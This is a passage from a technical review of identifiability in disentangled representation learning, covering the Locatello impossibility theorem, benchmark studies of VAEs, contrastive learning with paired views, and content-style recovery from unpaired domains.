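The condition on the derivatives means a small change in any one old variable changes all of the new ones. The equation means the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

The proof turns the variables into Gaussian ones, rotates them, and turns them back:

1. Replace each zᵢ by its percentile, the probability of a value no higher than zᵢ. The percentiles have a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Call this function g (not the image generator above).
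2. Replace each percentile by the number at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. Call this function h.
3. Multiply the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The new entries are still independent standard normal variables, but each is a mixture of all the entries from step 2.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

In symbols, f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h ∘ g. Only A mixes the variables, since the other steps treat each entry separately. To get infinitely many such functions, Locatello and colleagues use matrices of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are equal to one another. Here α can be any number between 0 and 0.5.

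The detour through the Gaussian is necessary because most distributions change when rotated. Two independent uniform variables fill a square, for example, and a square turned by 45 degrees no longer covers the same area. With the detour, and the same matrix as in the Gaussian example, f works as follows:

| Old variables | As normal variables | After mixing | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
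| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0, 1.28 | 0.91, −0.91 | 0.82, 0.18 |

Raising either of the old variables from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both new variables, yet the new variables are still uniformly distributed over the square.

### Independent component analysis

Statisticians had known of this problem for decades. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures, such as individual voices from several microphones in one room. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing can be any function, there are infinitely many solutions. They published a fuller account in 1999.

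*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the argument to a 1952 construction by Darmois. For example, height and weight are related, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. The same method gives a variable independent of the ratio of weight to height, or of almost any other function of the two, so almost any feature can serve as an "independent source". Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and describe their own contribution as explicitly constructing variables that are completely entangled with the original ones.

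### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a method finds a code that separates the variables z perfectly. The images could have exactly the same distribution if the true variables were f(z) instead. The method would then produce the same code, but that code would mix up all the true variables. No method that uses only the images can be right in both cases. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that this holds even with infinite data.

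The theorem requires variables with a density, so it covers slant but not the class of a digit, which has a similar problem. Suppose all ten digits are equally common in green and in orange. A content code could represent the digit in green images and the next digit up in orange ones, with 0 following 9. This code is independent of colour, and a decoder that is also given the colour can draw every image correctly. But a code of 7 would mean a seven in green and a six in orange. Making the content and style codes independent is therefore not enough to make the content code represent the digit.

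The theorem does not rule out success on a particular dataset, because it allows any generator, including contorted ones that a real network may be unable to represent or unlikely to learn. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions, or "inductive biases", about both the model and the data. The model has to favour one of the many solutions that fit, and that solution has to be the true one for the data. The theorem does not apply when the data contain more than single unlabelled images, for example pairs of views or domain labels.

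### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well existing methods worked in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of variational autoencoder at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. A seed determines the random numbers used in training, including the network's initial weights. All models had the same architecture and ten code entries. The datasets were mostly artificial images with known factors, such as an object's shape and position. The researchers used these factors only to score the finished models.

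Each method added a different penalty to the loss. Two limited how much information the code could hold, and the other four penalised dependence between its entries. The penalties generally made the entries of codes sampled from the encoder's distribution less correlated. But researchers usually use the mean of that distribution as the code, and with most of the methods the entries of these mean codes became more correlated as the penalty increased.

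The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Adding penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. The researchers fixed the range of strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. Even so, anyone who compared two methods on a few runs each could easily have picked the wrong one.

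Later results suggest that the seed's influence depends on the method and the dataset. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), one score for the β-VAE, the method of Higgins and colleagues, ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds on simple shapes. On coloured 3D scenes, the same score for FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between code entries, had a standard deviation of only 0.031.

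### Choosing a model without labels

Random variation would matter less if one could train many models and keep the best. Locatello and colleagues looked for a way to choose the best model using only quantities that don't require labels, such as reconstruction error and training loss, but found no consistent relationship between these and disentanglement scores.

They also chose the method and penalty strength on one dataset and used them on another. The table shows how often these settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model. A choice no better than random would do so about 50% of the time.

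| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The settings worked well only on the dataset and metric used to choose them, and choosing them requires labels for that dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models by adding images of a real robot arm. The results were nearly the same, at 81.9% in the easiest case and 52.7% in the hardest.

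As a partial solution, Duan and colleagues proposed in 2019 to prefer settings that produce similar codes from different seeds. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) still uses this method, but calls model selection without labels "notoriously difficult". Agreement between seeds does not guarantee a correct code, because a model could learn the same wrong mixture every time. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish learning the same representation in every run from learning the true factors.

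### Metrics that disagree

The study used six metrics of disentanglement. Five correlated with one another, strongly on three datasets and mildly on the rest, while the sixth, modularity, often gave different results. The longer version of the study includes two models whose codes look about equally well separated when decoded. The first scored higher than the second on the mutual information gap (MIG), at 0.66 against 0.33, but lower on another metric, DCI disentanglement, at 0.77 against 0.94.

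One reason is that the two metrics measure different things. For each factor, MIG takes the two code entries with the most information about it and divides the difference in information by the factor's entropy. It therefore penalises a code that stores slant in two entries, but not one that stores slant and brightness in the same entry. DCI disentanglement measures how many factors each entry helps to predict, so it penalises the second code but not the first. For separating content from style, mixing two factors in one entry is the more serious fault if one factor is content and the other is style.

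*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) tested the metrics on codes built directly from known factors, so that any wrong score had to come from the metric and not from training. Every metric tested failed in at least one common situation. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a matching code entry, reached 0.97 for entangled codes when the factors were correlated. DCI disentanglement gave a perfect score to codes that had lost nine of the ten factors. The most robust metric was R², which measures how well a linear predictor can recover the factors from the code, but it does not distinguish codes that give each factor its own entry from codes whose entries are linear mixtures of factors.

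### Learning from fewer examples

Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement did not reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each model's code, then divided the accuracy after 100 training examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. One dataset of 3D scenes was a partial exception, where better-separated codes helped one type of classifier when it had few examples.

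On some datasets, models with better disentanglement scores had higher accuracy overall. This could be because some of the metrics also give higher scores to codes that contain more information. The test was also limited, since few of the models separated the factors well and predicting the factors is only one use of a code. The longer version of the study cites work by van Steenkiste and colleagues in which disentangled codes did reduce the number of examples needed to learn visual reasoning puzzles.

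### The bias in variational autoencoders

Variational autoencoders sometimes find the right factors even when the data allow infinitely many solutions. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) give an explanation in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The encoder usually adds independent noise to each entry of the code. They showed that this noise favours decoders in which small changes to different entries change the image in orthogonal directions, much as in principal component analysis (PCA).

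This can be enough to rule out the rotated variables in the Gaussian example. Suppose an image has just two pixels, with values 3z₁ and z₂. Changing z₁ moves the image along (3, 0) and changing z₂ moves it along (0, 1), and these directions are orthogonal. Changing the new variable u₁ moves it along (2.12, 0.71), and changing u₂ moves it along (2.12, −0.71). The dot product of these directions is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, so they are not orthogonal and the model should learn the original variables instead. But if both original variables had equally large effects, the new directions would also be orthogonal, and the model could learn either pair.

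The bias therefore depends on the data as well as the network. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) argues that these models respond to small-scale structure in the data, which aligns with the true factors in the usual test datasets. The bias would help less without that alignment.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested the explanation in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* by removing this source of orthogonality. They replaced the encoder's independent noise with a more flexible distribution and left the rest of the model unchanged, including the pressure towards independent code entries. Average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.188 to 0.098 on simple shapes and from 0.535 to 0.184 on 3D scenes. This is good evidence that the pressure towards independence is not what makes these models work, or at least not on its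 own.

### Restricting the generator

Simon and colleagues also proved that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and a rescaling of each one, if the true generator has this orthogonality everywhere and meets some further technical conditions. The factors may depend on each other, as long as every combination of their values can occur.

Orthogonality alone leaves some ambiguity, so the requirement about combinations is also needed. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field. One can describe its position by two straight coordinates, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point, and both have orthogonal effects. On a rectangular field, every combination of the straight coordinates is possible, but not every combination of distance and angle, so the rule selects the straight coordinates. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select distance and angle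 instead.

They tested the theory with 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that model the distribution of the data. Ordinary flows fitted the data but failed to recover the factors. With an added penalty for non-orthogonal effects, the flows fitted equally well and often recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. Correlated factors can inflate MCC, one of the two measures of recovery, but the other measure also improved.

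Simon and colleagues say their result challenges the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem applies to arbitrary generators, while their result requires the generator to satisfy a strict condition, so the two do not contradict each other. The data in their tests with flows satisfied the condition by design, but real images may not. For example, thickening a pen stroke and brightening its ink both brighten some of the same pixels at the edge of the stroke, so their effects are not orthogonal.

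Work on blocks of variables is closer to the problem of content and style. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves that blocks can be recovered if they affect the data in suitably independent ways. The proof makes few assumptions about how the latent variables are distributed, but again relies on an assumption about the generator instead.

### Finding the rotation afterwards

Nelson and colleagues assume that the generator nearly preserves distances, so that changes of similar size in the factors cause changes of similar size in the image. Under this assumption, a plain autoencoder whose decoder also nearly preserves distances can recover the factors up to a rotation and a small error. Linear ICA can then find the rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian.

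Across four image datasets, the plain autoencoder averaged 0.39 on a measure of how well each code entry encoded only one factor. Adding ICA raised this to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. On the one dataset of real photographs, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, and the best method scored 0.51. Nelson and colleagues used the true factors to choose the training settings, as earlier work on this benchmark had done, so these are best-case scores, and the problem of choosing a model without labels remains.

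They also tried ICA on a large existing model of cell images. Here the content is the biological effect of altering a gene, and the style is technical variation between experiments. A classifier had to tell altered cells from normal ones on plates it had not seen in training. For a gene called MTOR, it scored 0.663 with the model's original codes, where guessing gives 0.5. Rescaling the codes so that their entries were uncorrelated and equally variable raised this to 0.690, and adding ICA raised it to 0.705. A random rotation of the rescaled codes, which contains the same information, scored 0.679. ICA gave the best result for all six genes tested, but it never improved on rescaling alone by more than 0.025.

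ICA used no labels here, but it did not show which entries were biological and which were technical. The classifier learned which ones to use from labelled cells. The result by Simon and colleagues has the same limitation, because recovering factors in an arbitrary order does not identify which of them are content. Even if a model separates every factor perfectly, sorting them into content and style codes requires information beyond the unlabelled images.

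That extra information can come from the design of the training procedure. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model by mixing parts of the codes of different images. The model separates attributes under one mixing rule and objects under another, with the same architecture and loss. The information can also come from labels. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) examines how well networks that model atoms separate geometry from chemical composition. The training task affected this separation more than building physical symmetries into the architecture did, although the problem was easier because both factors were known in advance.

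## What do pairs of views make recoverable?

Two pictures of the same digit in different colours give information that a single picture lacks, because whatever differs between them cannot be content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such pairs are enough to recover the content block. The proof allows style to depend on content and requires no labels for either. It also partly explains contrastive learning, a common way of training image encoders without labels.

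### The setting

The same generator f produces both views from the same content:

x = f(c, s), x̃ = f(c, s̃)

For each pair, a random subset of the style variables gets new values and the rest stay the same. If the style consists of ink colour and background colour, one pair might differ only in ink colour and another in both. In practice the second view is usually an augmentation, a copy of the image that a program has cropped, recoloured or rotated.

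Style may depend on content, as when sevens tend to be green. The influence cannot run the other way, because changing the colour would then change the digit. The theorem also needs these conditions:

- The generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The latent variables are continuous, and nearly every combination of their values can occur. Content can therefore influence style but not fix it completely.
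- Every style variable changes in some of the pairs, and its new value can land anywhere close to the old one.
- The code has exactly as many entries as there are content variables.

The goal is to recover the content as a block, which is known as block-identifiability. For an encoder g and some invertible function h, this means that

g(f(c, s)) = h(c) for all c and s

A code that is the same for every image fails because h would not be invertible, and a copy of the whole image fails because it changes with s.

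### The objective and the proof

The encoder outputs n_c numbers between 0 and 1, one for each content variable, and training minimises

L(g) = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term, alignment, is the average squared distance between the codes of the two views. A constant code makes this distance zero, so the term would be useless on its own. H is the entropy of the codes, which increases as they fill the available space more evenly. Its maximum here is 0, and only a uniform distribution reaches it. The loss therefore cannot fall below 0.

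The proof has four steps:

1. A code for the true content reaches 0. To build one, invert the generator, keep c, and turn its variables into independent percentiles by Darmois's construction. These percentiles are uniform, so the entropy is 0. Both views have the same c, so the distance is 0 too.
2. Any other minimiser must also reach 0. Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero. The two views of a pair then get the same code with probability 1, and the codes are uniform.
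3. Suppose that such a code depended on a style variable, such as the brightness of the ink. At some point its derivative with respect to brightness would not be zero, so within a small interval around that point, more brightness would always move the code in the same direction. A pair with one view just above the point and the other just below it would get two different codes. By continuity, the same would happen for all nearby values of the other variables. The conditions give this whole neighbourhood of pairs a positive probability, so the average distance would be above zero, which contradicts step 2.
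4. The code is therefore a function of content alone. It is also invertible, because a smooth function that turns a positive density into a uniform one cannot fold back on itself. With a single variable, a fold would need a turning point where the slope is zero, and the codes would pile up there with infinite density.

These steps do not require content and style to be independent. The mixture of slant and brightness that fitted single images also fails here, because it changes with brightness and would give the two views different codes.

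Von Kügelgen and colleagues also proved the same result for generative models that fit the distribution of the pairs, and for invertible encoders, which can be trained with the alignment term alone because they cannot collapse to a constant. Both kinds of model are hard to scale to large images.

### The link to contrastive learning

Contrastive learning takes a batch of K images, makes two views of each, and trains the encoder so that each view's code is closer to its partner's than to those of the other images. A popular loss, InfoNCE, is for image i

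−log [ exp(sim(gᵢ, g̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(gᵢ, g̃ⱼ)/τ) ]

where gᵢ and g̃ᵢ are the codes of its two views, sim measures how similar two codes are, the sum runs over all K images, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The numerator rewards alignment. The denominator penalises codes that lie close to those of other images. A constant code makes all the similarities equal, so the fraction is 1/K and the loss is log K, the same as for guessing the partner at random.

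As the number of other images grows, the denominator becomes an estimate of the entropy term. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a review, concludes that contrastive learning recovers content in this limit. The code from step 1 is also optimal for Barlow Twins, a method that makes the code's entries uncorrelated instead of comparing images, but other codes may be optimal for it too.

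The theorem covers only images from the same generator as the training data, so it cannot fully explain the success of contrastive learning. For example, *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) points to earlier experiments in which encoders trained only on simple images of noise recognised real objects with high accuracy.

### A test with known variables

To test the theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues created data by mixing five content and five style variables with a random three-layer network. They trained an encoder contrastively on pairs, then tried to predict the true variables from its code. They measured the predictions by R², the share of a variable's variance that the prediction explains.

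| Chance that a style variable changes | Correlations within each block | Style depends on content | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The code held almost all of the content in every case. The higher style scores have two causes. In the last row, style was a linear function of content plus noise, so even a perfect content code would predict much of it. For example, if a style variable equals a content variable plus independent noise of the same variance, a perfect content code predicts it with an R² of 0.5.

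In the third row, content and style were independent, so the style score of 0.37 means that some style got into the code. The content variables were correlated with each other, so three code entries were enough to hold nearly all of them, and the encoder used the spare entries for style. A high style score alone does not show whether it comes from style stored in spare entries or from dependence between content and style.

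### Causal3DIdent

To test with images, von Kügelgen and colleagues made Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered scenes. Each shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a cow, under a coloured spotlight. Many of the factors depend on one another, so that hares, for instance, tend to match the colours of their surroundings.

The researchers made pairs either by altering the finished image or by changing chosen factors in the scene. The code had eight entries. The table shows accuracy for the object's class and R² for the other factors.

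| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Hues changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
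| Positions changed in the scene | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

None of these changes alters the object's class, so the class should always count as content. With changes to the scene itself, the code always identified the class. With small crops alone, accuracy was 0.14, which is chance for seven classes, while the code captured the background hue perfectly. A small crop may miss most of the object but will usually include some background, and the background hue is a good way to tell images apart. Colour distortion removes that shortcut, and when it was combined with crops, the code identified the class every time.

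Von Kügelgen and colleagues go too far in describing class as the only content left under this combination, since the same code predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.93. Adding image rotation to small crops and colour distortion also unexpectedly brought the background hue back into the code.

The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for altered images. Class is a discrete variable, and one alteration often changes several factors in a correlated way. Colour distortion also produces combinations of colours that the renderer never would, because the renderer varies only the hue. Training uses a finite number of images and may not reach the best solution. When only the hues changed, the object's height should have been content, but the final code predicted it with an R² of only 0.15, compared with 0.88 for an earlier layer of the same network. The researchers suspect that with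 a limited number of images to compare, the network could tell them apart without using the height.

They also tested the augmentations on more than a million real photographs of a robot arm moving objects. Colour distortion again removed most of the background colour (R² of 0.09) and kept more of the arm's horizontal position (0.60), while small crops kept the background colour (1.00) and lost most of the position (0.21). No augmentation, including crops with colour distortion, gave a code that contained the object's shape. This was partly because shape was hard to predict from the photographs, as even a network trained with labels on the unaltered images reached only 0.25.

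### Augmentations decide what counts as content

The choice of augmentations determines the split between content and style. An encoder trained with colour distortion discards colour, which helps it recognise a teapot but could hurt it when reading a stained tissue sample. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes InfoMin, a proposed rule for choosing views that share the information needed for the task and as little else as possible. Following this rule requires knowing the task before training the encoder.

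### Codes that are too small or too large

A code with fewer entries than there are content variables can hold only a mixture of some of the content, while a code with more entries also includes style. For example, a six-entry code that depends on only five content variables lies on a five-dimensional surface inside a six-dimensional cube. This surface has no volume in the cube, so the code's entropy is minus infinity. Adding some style spreads the codes out and raises the entropy.

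Training estimates the entropy from a finite number of images, so in practice this penalty is finite and a stronger alignment term can outweigh it. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) multiplied the alignment term by a weight λ and raised λ until the two views had nearly identical codes. On simple coloured shapes, the standard weight gave a style R² of 0.75 with weak augmentations and 0.38 with strong ones. The higher weight reduced these to 0.08 and 0.04, while the content R² stayed at 1.0 in all cases.

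This makes the method less dependent on knowing the number of content variables, which nobody knows for real photographs. The tuning also needs no labels, since it uses only the distance between the two codes.

### Keeping the style

To keep the style for later tasks, Eastwood and colleagues added a style code for each group of augmentations. With colour distortion and rotation, they would make three kinds of pair:

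| Pair | What the two views share | Code trained to match |
|---|---|---|
| Different colours, different rotations | Content | Content code |
| Same colours, different rotations | Content and colour | Colour code |
| Different colours, same rotation | Content and rotation | Rotation code |

With alignment alone, the colour code could contain the content as well. The loss therefore also maximises the joint entropy of all the codes, which discourages storing the same information twice. A separate entropy term for the content code ensures that the content is stored there rather than spread over the style codes.

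Eastwood and colleagues proved that this recovers the content block and each style variable separately, but their proof also requires the content and all the style variables to be independent after augmentation. This holds if the augmentation picks a new colour without regard to the old one, but not if it only shifts the old colour and that colour depended on the content. They call the second case arguably the most realistic, and think recovering the style variables is infeasible there.

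An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used one style code for spatial changes and another for changes in appearance, then tested the result on 13 other tasks. The method improved performance on these tasks when the final codes were used, but reduced accuracy on ImageNet itself. Encoders of this kind usually end in a small extra network, the projector, and the features just before it work better for most purposes. Those features scored about 20 percentage points higher than the final codes, and the new method barely improved them or made them worse, so the theory did not lead to better features at the layer people normally use.

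### Unmixing the content

Block-identifiability leaves the content variables mixed, so a code may hold their sums and differences rather than the variables themselves. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) proposes augmentations that separate the variables. These augmentations vary the content slightly from view to view around a fixed average, by an amount that depends on a strength recorded for each image.

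Suppose each image has a strength t, and its views shift the object horizontally with variance eᵗ and vertically with variance e²ᵗ. The sum and the difference of the two positions, each divided by √2, then have covariance (eᵗ − e²ᵗ)/2. This is 0 at t = 0, where both variances are 1, and −2.34 at t = 1, where they are 2.72 and 7.39. A learner that requires entries to be uncorrelated across the views of every image can therefore reject the sum and the difference, but it could not do so if the two variances were always equal.

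Smith proved that in a Gaussian model, factors can be recovered individually, up to order, scale and offset, if their variances respond differently to the strength. Recovery was nearly perfect on synthetic data, and the code entries also matched the true factors better on images of simple shapes. The image augmentations targeted factors that Smith already knew, so the method can separate known factors but cannot yet discover new ones.

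### More than two views

A patient may have an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, and each of these shows only part of the patient's condition. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extended the theorem to any number of views that each depend on only some of the latent variables. Content then means whatever a given set of views has in common. In their main example, four views depend on six variables:

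| View | Variables |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share the block of variables {1, 2, 3, 5}, and views 1 and 3 share {1, 2, 3, 4}. Aligning the codes of each pair while maximising entropy recovers each block. The overlap of two recoverable blocks, here {1, 2, 3}, is also recoverable. So is the remainder of the first block, variable 5, if it is independent of the overlap. Repeating these steps can sometimes isolate single variables.

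Training a separate encoder for every combination of views would quickly become impractical, so Yao and colleagues use one encoder per view, with switches that select the entries shared by each combination. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, they choose the one that shares the most entries. In theory this removes the need to know the size of each content block, but finding that solution is hard. In their main test with images and text, they specified which entries were shared.

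Adding a view can reduce the content that all views share. *DISCERN* (2026), a paper on medical data, gives the example of two views that share evidence missing from a third, so the content common to all three cannot include it. If an X-ray and an MRI scan both show a fracture, adding a blood test could thus remove the fracture from the shared content, unless the model also keeps what smaller groups of views have in common. Augmented copies of one photograph are a different case because they are all meant to show the same thing. *A Principled Framework for Multi-View Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that using four such copies instead of two raised classification accuracy with its methods, but it did not measure whether the representation recovered the content.

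An image and its caption are also a pair of views. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that the shared block is recoverable even when each medium has its own generator and its own private variables, such as the phrasing of a caption. But Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SmartCLIP*, point out that short captions of the same image may describe different parts of it. If one caption mentions only the dog and another only the ball, there is no fixed block that every caption shares with its image. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that earlier proofs largely neglect such mismatches.

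With augmentations, the designer can at least try to keep the content the same. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* argues that when the views occur naturally, the hypothesis that their content is the same needs support in each case.

### A test on a physical system

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested the method of Yao and colleagues on real measurements with known causes. Their apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, several sensors and two rotating polarising filters. Its five controls are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters.

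The camera image depends on all five settings, which are the three colours and the angles of the two filters. A second view, from lamp sensors placed before the filters, depends only on the colours. Two more views each measure the angle of one filter. The content shared by the image and the lamp sensors should therefore be the colours, and the content shared by the image and an angle sensor should be that angle. Gamella and colleagues trained on 60,000 observations and specified for the method which code entries were shared.

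The method recovered the colours, even though different lamp settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates the theorem's requirement of an invertible generator. It failed to recover either angle, although the angles looked easier because an angle sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle itself. The encoders for the angle sensors worked, but the image encoder did not pick up the angles. The images did contain this information, since a network with the same architecture could predict the angles from them when trained with labels.

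The method did no better on noise-free simulated data, so noise in the real measurements does not explain the failure. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the way the angles appear in the images makes them hard to learn without labels. The filters mainly dim the light, by an amount that depends on the difference between the two angles, and the individual angles show only in reflections around the edge of the image. The researchers could not rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped.

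## Can content and style be recovered from unpaired domains?

Pairs of views are often impossible to get. A shelter can photograph many cats and many dogs, but no photograph of a dog is the counterpart of a particular cat. With unpaired data, a model has only the images and their domain labels. Without pairs to match, methods usually match the distribution of content codes across domains, as MUNIT does. This does not guarantee that the codes represent the right content.

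Suppose content is a single number c, such as the slant of a digit, and is uniform between 0 and 1 in two domains. The ink is always a shade of green in the first domain and a shade of orange in the second, so the styles never overlap. A model could encode content as c in green images and as 1 − c in orange ones. Since 1 − c is also uniform, the content codes have the same distribution in both domains. They are independent of the shade, and a decoder that also receives the style code can redraw every image perfectly. But the model incorrectly translates a green digit with a slant of 0.2 into an orange digit with a slant of 0.8, because both have the content code 0.2.

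*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a Gaussian variable x with mean μ has the same distribution as 2μ − x. Under mild conditions, every continuous distribution allows rearrangements like this. The same paper shows existing translation methods changing a 7 into another digit when the task was only to rotate it. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows such errors in generative adversarial networks and in flow matching, a newer technique that moves samples gradually from one distribution to another.

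### Domain variability

To rule out such solutions, most theorems about unpaired domains assume domain variability. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines it as follows. Let A be any set of content-style pairs that has positive probability in every domain. If A is not of the form B × S, where B is a set of content values and S is the set of all styles, then at least two domains must give A different probabilities.

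The slant example violates this assumption. Let A be the set of pairs with c below one half in the first domain and above one half in the second. Whether a pair belongs to A depends on its style, so A is not of the form B × S, but its probability is one half in both domains. The pairs in A are exactly those whose images have a content code below one half.

The proof uses the assumption to exclude codes like that one. If the content codes have the same distribution in every domain, then any range of code values has the same probability in every domain, and so does the set of true latent values that map to it. By the assumption, this set must have the form B × S, so the content code does not depend on style.

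Whenever content is continuous and independent of style, sets like A exist however many domains there are, although Kong and colleagues think they are very unlikely to exist when there are many sufficiently different domains. To construct one, we can choose any group of content values with total probability one half and divide the styles into any two groups. The set contains the chosen content values paired with styles from the first group, and all other content values paired with styles from the second. For any given style, the probability that the content puts an example in the set is one half, so the set has probability one half in every domain. The assumption as written therefore never holds for such data, even when the styles overlap.

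The proof needs the assumption only for sets that a smooth content code can pick out, so a weaker version would be enough. But this version also fails once content has two variables. Suppose slant c₁ and width c₂ are independent standard normal variables, and the style s is brightness. A model could use the content code

ĉ₁ = c₁ cos s − c₂ sin s, ĉ₂ = c₁ sin s + c₂ cos s

This rotates the content by an angle that depends on the brightness. Rotation does not change the joint distribution of two such variables, so the code has the same distribution at every brightness and in every domain. If we translate a digit with slant 1 and width 0 from brightness 0 to brightness 1.57, the result has slant 0 and width −1. Adding more domains would not prevent this. The same construction works for other continuous distributions if we first convert the variables to Gaussian ones, as in the impossibility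 proof by Locatello and colleagues.

Domain variability is therefore a weak basis for these theorems. Where recovery works in practice, something else must explain it, such as a restriction on the generator or the network's tendency to learn simple functions.

### What each approach assumes

Besides domain variability, Kong and colleagues assume that all latent variables are independent within each domain. Shaoan Xie and others used the same conditions in a 2023 paper on generating images. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) requires independence only between the content and style blocks. The other two approaches allow style to depend on content but restrict the generator. Hanqi Yan and others assumed in 2023 that style affects few of the observed features. Timilsina and colleagues assume that content and style change the image in orthogonal directions.

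| Work | Relation of content and style | Other main conditions | What the theorem recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues; Xie and others (2023) | All variables independent within a domain | Domain variability; 2d + 1 sufficiently different domains for d style variables | Content as a block, each style variable separately |
| Yan and others (2023) | May be dependent | Style affects fewer features than content does, and they affect separate features | Content and style |
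| Shrestha and Fu | Independent blocks | Domain variability; two domains can be enough; the sizes of the blocks may be unknown | Content and style as blocks |
| Timilsina and colleagues | May be dependent | Domain variability; orthogonal directions of change | Content and style as blocks |

Each approach's conditions are doubtful in some cases. Lighting depends on an object's shape, which violates the independence condition. Timilsina and colleagues also doubt that sparse influence holds for single-cell data, where each latent variable may affect many measurements.

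### Independent components

Kong and colleagues need 2d + 1 domains to recover d style variables individually. Their condition is that the slope and curvature of each variable's log density differ between domains in enough independent ways. For a single Gaussian style variable s with mean μ and variance σ², the slope is −(s − μ)/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ². The condition fails if three domains differ only in their means, because the curvature is then the same in all of them. It holds if one domain differs from the first in its mean and another differs from the first in its variance.

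The proof compares log densities across domains. Content has the same density in every domain, so its terms cancel, leaving equations that involve only style. With enough domains, these equations imply that each true style variable depends on only one learned variable.

To test the theory, Kong and colleagues used two content variables and two style variables, for which the theorem needs five domains. They measured content recovery by R² and the recovery of individual style variables by the mean correlation coefficient.

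| Domains | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

More domains clearly helped, though the scores are averages over only three runs. The two content variables were independent standard normals, so the rotated code above would have fitted these data perfectly. The model mostly did not learn such codes, and the theorem cannot explain why.

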